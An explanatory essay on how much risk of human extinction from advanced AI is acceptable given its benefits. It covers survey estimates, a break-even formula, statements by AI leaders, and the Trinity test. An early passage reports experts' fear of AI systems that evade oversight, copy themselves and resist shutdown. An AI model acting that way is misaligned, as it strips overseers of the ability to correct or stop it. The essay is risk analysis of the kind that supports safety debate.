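# What probability of human extinction is acceptable in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI

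## What it means to accept a probability of extinction

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means systems that match or surpass humans at most intellectual work. Many of the people who build or study it think it could cure diseases and make the world far richer, but also that it could kill everyone. Anyone who believes both has to decide how high a probability of extinction the benefits can justify.

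Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two ways experts fear AI could cause a catastrophe. People might use very capable AI to make biological or other weapons, or they might lose control of systems that evade oversight, copy themselves and resist being shut down. The subject became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he accused both AI companies of racing recklessly to build systems they can neither fully control nor understand.

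### An estimate of the risk and a limit on it

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's belief about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A risk threshold, which economists call a cutoff, is the highest probability of extinction at which someone would still go ahead with advanced AI. It depends on that person's values as well as their beliefs.

If two people both have a p(doom) of 10%, but one has a threshold of 1% and the other a threshold of 20%, the first will want to stop and the second will want to build. New facts about AI systems may not resolve their disagreement. Two people who would both refuse any risk above 5% will also disagree if one estimates the risk at 2% and the other at 40%.

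A survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, gives some evidence that estimates and preferences come apart in practice. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, 51% of the researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10% or more. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Even if everyone who wanted to slow down belonged to the more worried half, about one researcher in six (51% less 34%, or 17%) must have put the risk at 10% or more without choosing a slower pace. (The pace question did not mention extinction, so the answers are not thresholds.)

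A person's limit is a stated threshold if they give it in words or numbers, and an implied threshold if an observer has to infer it from their actions and beliefs. An engineer who puts p(doom) at 15% and keeps building AI seems to accept a 15% risk, unless she thinks the danger would be just as great if she stopped.

### Extinction, disempowerment and loss of control

"Doom" covers several outcomes, including extinction, permanent disempowerment and loss of control. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, means extinction. He told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that he is talking about everyone on the planet dying. Permanent disempowerment would leave people alive, perhaps many of them and perhaps in comfort, but never again able to decide their own future. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways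 humans cannot stop. It could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, or people might regain control. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the danger of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which need not kill anybody.

The best-known surveys of researchers combine the first two outcomes. AI Impacts asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) adapted this wording for a lecture audience at Harvard. A researcher who answers 10% may believe that extinction accounts for nearly all of that probability or almost none of it. Reports that AI researchers see "a 10% chance of extinction" therefore overstate what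 the researchers said.

Other polls cover events other than extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which, on separate questions, 63% of Americans thought loss of control likely and 53% thought the destruction of humanity likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* concerns a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, "catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030, but those figures are not estimates of p(doom).

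### The break-even rule

Suppose a world that never builds advanced AI has value V0, and a world that builds it successfully has a higher value V1. Extinction counts as zero. If p is the probability of extinction, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p) × V1, because the value V1 arrives only if people survive. Going ahead beats never going ahead when

(1 − p) × V1 > V0.

Rearranging gives the threshold:

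**p\* = 1 − V0/V1**

If success would make the future 5% more valuable, V1 is 1.05 times V0 and the threshold is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. If the future would be worth twice as much, the threshold is 50%, and if it would be worth ten times as much, 90%. The threshold is roughly equal to the gain when the gain is small, and approaches 100% when the gain is very large. Many people find that last result hard to accept, and much of the argument over acceptable risk is about whether V1 can be so many times V0, and for whom.

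The rule also shows how our two people with a p(doom) of 10% could disagree without either making a mistake. One refuses the risk because she expects AI to add 5% to the value of the future, while the other accepts it because he expects AI to double that value.

Three of the rule's assumptions matter a good deal. The first is that every future without extinction is a success, when AI might instead change little. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* raises this against those who would take the risk for the benefits, arguing that AI strong enough to cure all diseases is also much more likely to be strong enough to kill us, so many of the safe futures are disappointing ones. To correct for this, V1 should be the average value of all futures in which people survive. If there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 50% chance that little changes and a 40% chance that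 the value of the future doubles, that average is about 1.44 times V0, and the threshold drops from 50% to about 31%.

The value of zero assigned to extinction does not apply to disempowerment. If the bad outcome has value D, the threshold becomes (V1 − V0)/(V1 − D). If success doubles the value of the future, and people without power would live in a world half as good as one without AI, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. If their world would be so bad that its value is −V0, the threshold falls to 33%. A person may therefore reasonably accept a higher probability of one outcome than of the other, and a survey answer that combines the two is hard to compare with any threshold.

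The rule compares building AI now with never building it, but most people are choosing between building it now and building it later. Suppose again that success would double the value of the future, and that the risk of extinction today is 10%. Building now is worth 1.8 times V0, far better than never building. But if ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 2% and reduce the value of success by 5%, waiting is worth about 1.86 times V0. Waiting is then the better choice, even though a 10% risk is well under the rule's threshold.

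### Risk over time and risk that one actor adds

Some dangers come once. If the whole risk lay in the first day of running a system able to overpower humanity, that would be a one-off risk, and the world would either come through it or not. Other dangers last as long as the exposure does, and for these a hazard rate, a probability per month or per year, is the natural measure. To turn a hazard rate into a probability, multiply the rate by the length of the exposure to get the accumulated hazard H, and then compute

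1 − exp(−H).

At an extinction risk of 1% a month for a year, the monthly rates add up to H = 0.12, and the probability of extinction within the year is about 11%. It is slightly below 12% because each month's risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier months. The same monthly rate gives a probability of 45% over five years and 70% over ten.

A probability over several years can also be converted to an annual one, which makes claims easier to compare. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on the safety of Anthropic's models, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, so someone who tolerates "only 1% a month" tolerates roughly eleven times as much. An estimate with no time period cannot be converted this way. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives both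 kinds of estimate from researchers, one of about 50% with no time limit and one of 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development.

People still face a risk of death or extinction while AI is delayed. This background risk lowers V0 and so raises the threshold. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated that if AI progresses slowly, about 30% of all global catastrophic risk this century would come from AI and the rest from other causes.

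All these figures describe the total risk to the world. A company or country deciding whether to go ahead needs to know how much its own decision would change that risk, given what others would do. If the world faces a 10% risk with a company in the race and 9.5% without it, the company adds half a percentage point. It should weigh that against the benefits it adds, which may also be small.

### Expected deaths

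Converting a probability of extinction into expected deaths shows how much is at stake even when the percentage is close to zero. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of people alive, about 8.3 billion according to Scripps News. That is 830 million deaths at a probability of 10%, 83 million at 1%, 8.3 million at one in a thousand, and 8,300 at one in a million.

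A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths, which is an average over one outcome where nobody dies of it and another where everybody does. The average lets one compare extinction risk with ordinary dangers that kill a steady number of people each year. But it leaves out the people who would otherwise have been born later, and it counts a 1% chance of losing the whole species as no worse than 83 million certain deaths in a population that survives.

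### Current estimates

| Source | Who answered, and when | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares, citing AI Impacts | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Portfolio, citing AI Impacts | AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
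| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard lecture, March 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median answer 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
| SmarterArticles, citing YouGov | 1,770 US adults, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | 53% "somewhat" or "very" likely |

The December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, is the most useful of these for the views of researchers at large. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. According to Portfolio, the sample probably underrepresents researchers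 at the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers also predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

The median doubled between the two rounds while the mean hardly moved, which fits a shift among researchers in the middle of the range better than a general rise in alarm. Small changes in wording also affect the results. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts maintains in its *FAQ* on the survey that people underrate the robustness of its method because of misunderstandings.

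The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are more recent and more precise about time. If AI progress is rapid, its panel's median forecast is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which looks more like a hazard lasting decades than a single moment of danger. Extinction within five years would count as a death toll above 10%, so these figures are a rough upper limit on the typical panelist's probability of sudden extinction from AI. They do not cover disempowerment without mass death.

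The Harvard figures mostly reflect selection. The audience had chosen to attend a talk by Soares based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and were told to assume that nobody intervened. For the public, "somewhat likely" does not specify a numerical probability. A six-country poll for Politico in September 2026 has the same limitation. Between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

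### Why nobody can check the estimates

An estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction cannot be checked against outcomes the way an insurer can check an estimate that 1% of houses in a district will flood each year. Human extinction has never happened, AI of the relevant kind has no long record, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who puts the probability at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is making a wild guess, Axios reports. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News that such claims cannot be proved or disproved, which puts them outside science.

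Her objection is right about the current forecasts, and waiting will do little to help. Suppose we equally trust two forecasters, one who gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another who gives 1%. The first gives survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so if humanity survives the decade, our trust in the second should rise from 50% to only about 52%. Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the AI Impacts question. The figure in the title matches the human median from December 2024, but the models learned from human writing, which very probably includes earlier surveys.

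Estimates of p, the probability of extinction, cannot be checked, but that does not make the risk zero or mean that a decision can wait for a better number. People who refuse to estimate p still have to choose whether to build advanced AI. Even an estimate that cannot be checked can show which decisions depend on the value of p. If AI promised a future only 5% better, the threshold for acceptable risk would be 4.8%. The middle half of the researchers' answers runs from 1% to 25%, so the choice would depend on which researchers one believed. If AI promised a future twice as good, the threshold would be 50%, far above that range, and someone who accepted that promise could go ahead on the estimates of at least three in four researchers.

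## What AI leaders and researchers say they would accept

Several of the best-known p(doom) figures come from people who run AI companies, but they usually estimate the chance of a catastrophe without saying how high it would have to be for them to stop. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives Elon Musk's figure as up to 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that covers much more than extinction. Neither figure is a threshold for acceptable risk. Amodei has since argued for a slower pace, so he presumably finds the present course too risky, but his limit could be 20% or 1%.

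A few people have gone further and named a limit, or at least a risk they would refuse.

### What Sam Altman would refuse

In an interview with Fortune on September 11, 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was "unacceptable" to take a 10% chance of killing everyone before the decade is out, and that nobody should take a risk "anywhere close to that" (The Business Times, *‘Ill-advised moment’*, 2026). His interviewer, Shontell (2026), summarises his view more strictly in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, writing that no gamble with humanity is OK.

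A threshold of zero would rule out any project with even the smallest chance of killing everyone, which probably includes most work on advanced AI. Altman's wording allows some risk, well below 10%, but he did not say how far below. A 1% risk, if he considers that low enough, would mean 83 million expected deaths.

Sam Altman can set a low limit on risk and keep building as long as he thinks OpenAI stays under it, which he claims it does. According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he said that OpenAI had never taken a 10% risk and never would, and that its current flagship model did not threaten humanity's existence. But he also said that no company had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. His confidence therefore concerns current models, and the case for building more advanced ones depends on safety work that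 nobody has finished.

Sam Altman promised to stop if he had to, telling Fortune he would be "happy to stand up in front of the company and our investors" and announce a decision badly against their financial interest. OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026), an article on a Spanish news site, reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most powerful models until it could present a safety case. A cautious person unsure of the risk would do the same, but Altman also wrote on X on September 14 that slowing down did not mean stopping.

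In October, Sam Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, according to Business Standard's *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. As examples, he listed hacks, scams and misuse. He expected people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than harm with the technology, and he would not accept a single company deciding who gets it. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that he also would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

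The two interviews are consistent. Altman tolerates harms that society can recover from but sets a much lower limit on those it could not recover from. His comparison of good and bad uses weighs ordinary benefits against ordinary damage, so it does not show what probability of extinction he would accept.

### The Faust parameter and a limit for each model

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI when he published the blog post *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. His examples were open problems in mathematics, the quantum theory of gravity, what came before the Big Bang and why anything exists. He wrote that his own Faust parameter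 "might be as high as 0.02".

A 2% chance of extinction means about 166 million expected deaths. Under the break-even rule, a 2% threshold fits someone who thinks the answers would make the future about 2% more valuable, which is a modest value to place on all of them. The bargain offers only knowledge, and someone who would accept a 2% risk for that might accept more if cures and wealth came with it, so the Faust parameter is not quite a threshold for advanced AI as a whole.

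One reader replied that the probability of doom could not reasonably be lower than 30%, and that Aaronson's position was therefore inconsistent. If that estimate were right, Aaronson's own 2% limit would require him to oppose the technology, at least if answers were all it offered. Other readers mistook this limit for his estimate of the risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a March 2023 post, Aaronson said he had never given such an estimate. He then gave one, also around 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

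Aaronson favoured proceeding "with extreme caution" because he thought AI about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it, perhaps likelier, and because he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even without AI. He did not argue from the match between the two numbers, which would put the risk just within the limit. His reasoning weighs the risk from AI against the background risk that AI might remove, so a person who follows it has no fixed limit. He could accept a 5% chance that AI ends humanity if he saw a 6% chance that AI would prevent extinction from some other cause.

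Before OpenAI released GPT-5, a supporter of pausing AI development proposed a far lower limit in an online discussion, about a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction for each new GPT model. The supporter guessed that GPT-5 would carry roughly that much risk, and would have been content with releasing it and then pausing development. Another participant multiplied 1 in 10,000 by 8 billion people, got 800,000 expected deaths among people alive now, and called the proposal wild.

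Somebody fairly replied that any choice affecting the whole species involves enormous numbers of lives, and that the original writer had expected AI to reduce other threats to humanity. Reducing the probability of extinction from another cause by 2 in 10,000 would save 1.6 million lives in expectation, twice the 800,000 expected deaths. Even a tiny probability of extinction means a large number of expected deaths, but that doesn't settle whether the risk is too high.

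Someone else, who agreed that taking the risk would be wild, argued that the expected toll would be far greater because a model that might kill everybody might also kill smaller numbers of people. Using a statistical distribution fitted to deaths in wars, they estimated 67.6 million expected deaths. The point about smaller catastrophes is sound, but the calculation is wrong because the distribution starts at 25.3 million deaths, which would mean that every release of a new model kills at least that many people.

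### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The question of why companies keep building AI despite the risk reached a mass audience in the second week of September 2026, when Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*. Axios reported that the post drew over 110 million views within days.

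He claimed that many people at OpenAI kept developing AI without really taking in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but raced anyway because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers voice more fear in private than to the press.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon within minutes, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, built by systems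 that improve themselves. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, which lends some support to Coxon's account of private fears.

Outsiders find it hard to understand how a safety researcher can see a 10% chance of extinction and still go to work. Axios compared him to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison conveys the alarm, but the passengers could refuse to board, and Boeing could stop building the aircraft without expecting a rival to build the same one.

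The company leaders gave quite different answers. Anthropic at first declined to comment. Later, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*, it said that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". It also said that it built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that companies would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of releases. It named no probability at which the risks would outweigh the benefits. Amodei said that the technology itself was not in question but that its risks were serious. He called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agreed.

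Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most advanced AI runs on, told a Goldman Sachs conference that Coxon's claims were untrue. He had earlier called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". Clément Delangue, the head of the AI platform Hugging Face, questioned Coxon's expertise and compared him to an air-conditioning repairman asked about climate change. Neither man addressed how much risk he would accept in these remarks. Someone who thinks the probability of extinction is close to zero can go ahead with advanced AI under almost any threshold.

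Coxon did not name a threshold either. He told the BBC there was "a strong chance that we could all die" if progress continued at its current rate. In interviews collected in the International Business Times article *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said current models posed no risk of extinction and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. He did not expect a slowdown to work without China. He objected partly to who was making the decision, calling it a gamble "that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

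### Inferring a threshold from conduct

Whether someone keeps building advanced AI or resigns is an unreliable guide to how much risk they would accept, because the risk often doesn't depend on one person's choice, and people often don't make that choice by comparing the risk with the benefits. Continuing despite a high p(doom) may therefore not mean that someone accepts that risk, and resigning over the danger may not mean that they have a lower limit.

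Altman's history shows how misleading it can be to infer the risk someone accepts from their stated estimate and their conduct. In June 2015 he told a technology conference that "AI will probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", though great companies would arise in the meantime. He then announced that he had just funded a new venture in AI safety research, which SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from a Stanford economics institute, identifies as OpenAI. Taken literally, he believed the risk was over 50% and helped found an AI company anyway, which implies that he found that risk acceptable. In 2026 he called a risk of 10% unacceptable. His conduct is consistent with a change of mind about the acceptable risk, but also with his having spoken loosely in 2015, expected others to build AI whatever he did, or believed that OpenAI's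 research would reduce the danger.

Joe Carlsmith has explained his position in more detail than most. He is a philosopher who studied AI risk for about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, then joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He also wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction or disempowerment. Someone who knew only these facts would conclude that he accepts a risk of at least 10%.

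Carlsmith explicitly rejects that risk. He does not believe that medical, economic and similar benefits currently justify it, and he thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to delay superintelligence for at least a few years while safety improves. He sees only one viable justification for building it now, which is that someone else might build it anyway. He would like governments and companies to ensure that nobody builds it until they understand far better how to do so safely. He gives no number, but his threshold for the world as a whole must be lower than his estimate of the risk, although his job suggests the opposite.

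He took the job because he thinks his work there may lower the total risk. He believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, even though it helps speed up the race, because it can publish research on dangerous behaviour in its models, set an example for the industry and support regulation. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he concedes that a fair comparison must include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He also thinks his own work could be worth doing even if the company as a whole did harm.

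One commenter said the essay fully justified not working at Anthropic, even though Carlsmith had concluded the opposite, and argued that Carlsmith could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. The commenter may be right, but the dispute is over how a worried person can best reduce the risk. Being wrong about that would not make Carlsmith more tolerant of extinction.

The same difficulty arises with anyone who works on safety. Hubinger works on the problem that frightens him, so his staying at Anthropic is weak evidence that he accepts a 10% risk. Christiano wrote that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. In the same week he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Joining that committee makes sense for someone who wants to prevent this outcome, as well as for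 someone willing to risk it.

The inference also fails if people do not act on their estimates. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson says, with some irony, that he got his 2% by taking the geometric mean of what his friends in the rationalist community might consider sane, about 50%, and what his other friends might, about 0.1%, so that both groups would sneer at him equally. It would be unwise to infer a precise risk tolerance from the behaviour of someone with such an estimate. Coxon's remark about OpenAI staff who have not taken in the stakes suggests a more serious version of this problem, in which people repeat a frightening number but plan their careers as if it were zero.

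Hubinger regards current models as low-risk, and someone who thinks the danger lies in later systems can keep working now and plan to stop before those systems arrive. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so against its commercial interest. A reader asked him which conditions would call for that. Unless he or the company answers, it is hard to distinguish an intention to stop later from a willingness to accept a high risk.

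Anyone can use the excuse that others would build it anyway, including people who simply want to take part. Carlsmith himself gives that as an example of a bad justification. A better test is whether a person would stop if all rivals verifiably stopped too. Carlsmith supports such an arrangement, and Coxon told the BBC that people at the AI companies are completely serious when they ask for regulation, because they feel trapped in a race. Someone who believed that p was 10% and would still build superintelligence with no rival left could not use the excuse. The economist Charles Jones suggests in the SIEPR article that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person does. That is plausible, but the fact that they keep building does not establish it.

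### The statements side by side

| Person | Date | Estimate | Stated threshold | Reason for continuing or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | September–October 2026 | No figure; says OpenAI's current model is no existential threat | Well below 10% by the end of the decade | Expects very large benefits, including cures for diseases; promises to stop if necessary |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 (estimate), September 2026 (reason) | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | None | Does not question the technology itself; wants a slower pace |
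| Elon Musk | Reported September 2026 | Up to 20% | None | Supports Amodei's call for a slower pace |
| Scott Aaronson | February–March 2023 | About 2% | Up to 2%, in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions | Thinks AI at least as likely to save humanity as to end it |
| Supporter of an AI pause | Before GPT-5 | About 1 in 10,000 for GPT-5 | About 1 in 10,000 for each new GPT model | Hopes AI will reduce other risks; would pause after GPT-5 |
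| Joe Carlsmith | November 2025 | 10% or more | No number, but lower than the present risk | Thinks others would build it anyway and that his work may help |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% within ten years | None | Considers current models low-risk; works on alignment |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | "A strong chance" at the current pace | None | Resigned; says the companies are gambling with people's lives |

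The three numerical limits are hard to compare because they cover different exposures to risk. Aaronson would accept a one-time 2% risk in exchange for all the answers, whereas the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each new model. Two hundred models at that limit would add up to a risk of about 2%, which a company releasing four models a year would take fifty years to reach.

Altman's limit depends on the time period. Responding to talk of a 10% risk, he rejected a 10% chance "by the end of the decade", which was Coxon's deadline. Hubinger had said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over those years, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Altman could call a 10% risk by the end of 2030 unacceptable and still accept the course Hubinger fears, if he does not regard 4% as "anywhere close" to 10%.

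## Near-zero limits in the Trinity test and particle collider reviews

Aaronson's 2% and the pause supporter's 1 in 10,000 are both high compared with the limits some physicists have named for their own experiments. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. In 1999 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, considered whether a new collider could destroy the planet. People who think a deliberate risk of ending humanity must be close to zero often cite these cases. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reviews both and concludes that scientists disagree about the limit but usually want it to be extremely small.

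### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, met a few other physicists at Berkeley. They were studying a bomb in which the heat from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, would start fusion, the joining of light ones. Edward Teller noticed that the same heat might start fusion in the surrounding air or water, according to Ord (2022), a history of the bomb by the philosopher Toby Ord. If two nitrogen nuclei in the air fused and released enough energy to make their neighbours fuse, the reaction could spread around the world.

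Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. According to Bethe, Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as he returned. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943, but Bethe and Ord both put the episode in 1942.) At Los Alamos, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski go through the problem much more thoroughly.

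By the time of the test, the danger had become a joke, and Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe says Fermi did this to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried only that the bomb might fizzle, because he had helped design the device that started the chain reaction. But James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw a flash so much bigger and longer than he expected that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

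Some arguments about new technology use a different version of the story. In a remark published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its then director Jason Matheny said that by one account Fermi thought the probability of ignition was as high as 10%, and that physicists showed why ignition was impossible only after the test. Bethe's account contradicts the second claim, and Ord also writes that the calculations began at once. The mistake may have arisen because the best-known report on the subject is dated August 1946, over a year after the test.

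### The 1946 report

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote that report, which remained classified until 1973. They reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Fast particles from each fusion reaction heat the nuclei around them, but the nuclei pass part of their energy to electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past other charged particles. Air is so transparent to this radiation that nearly all of it escapes without heating the air.

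The three physicists compared the rates of energy gain and loss over a range of temperatures. The ignition point would be the temperature, if there was one, at which the gain caught up with the loss. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose to overstate the danger. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that every sufficiently hard collision produced a reaction, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any likely reaction could release. Later experiments suggest that they overstated the reaction rate by at least a factor of two.

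Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report called the safety factor, was very large at the temperatures a bomb could produce, but fell as the air got hotter, reaching a low of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. To sustain such a temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, since in a smaller one the fast particles would escape before giving up their energy. The report estimated that this would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. The plutonium core of the Trinity bomb was about nine centimetres across. In a ball of air that big, hot electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light (Compton scattering). The report concluded that this extra loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

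The last page is more cautious. It mentions a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way, and warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might spread catastrophic contamination around the world. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances. Igniting an ocean would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than real oceans contain.

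### Three in a million, or one in three million

Compton's limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, based on her interview with him. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the Earth was "more than approximately three in one million". She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower and the project continued.

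Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, a limit nine times as strict as three in a million. Buck's text supports the higher figure, as does Bethe's 1976 rebuttal, in which he denies that there was ever a probability of "slightly less than three parts in a million". Somebody probably inverted the figure later. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Buck's figure corresponds to roughly 7,000 expected deaths and Horgan's to fewer than 800.

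It is doubtful that Compton ever set a numerical limit. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus notes that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. The corresponding passage of the memoir gives no number but sets a stricter condition, that nobody should ever make a bomb unless the calculations showed firmly that it could not explode the air or the sea. AI Impacts thinks the figure is probably genuine because Compton never disputed it, but he died only three years after the article appeared.

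Compton wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This fits poorly with a limit based on weighing the benefits. Under the break-even rule, a threshold of three in a million implies that the bomb would make the future only 0.0003% better, which is a strange view for someone who thought the alternative might be a Nazi victory. Either he did not weigh the risk against the benefits, or he was thinking of a future so long that even decades of tyranny would barely reduce its total value.

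### Whether there was a probability at all

Bethe objected to more than Buck's reporting. In 1976 he wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." If he was right, the Manhattan Project never accepted any risk of extinction, and we can't use Trinity to judge how much risk is acceptable.

This is correct as a statement about nature. Repeating the Trinity test a million times would not burn the atmosphere three times. But the people deciding whether to go ahead in 1945 had only their own calculations to rely on, and they could be more or less confident in those. That confidence is also a probability, and it can be below 100%, such as 99.999%, even when the true chance of disaster is zero.

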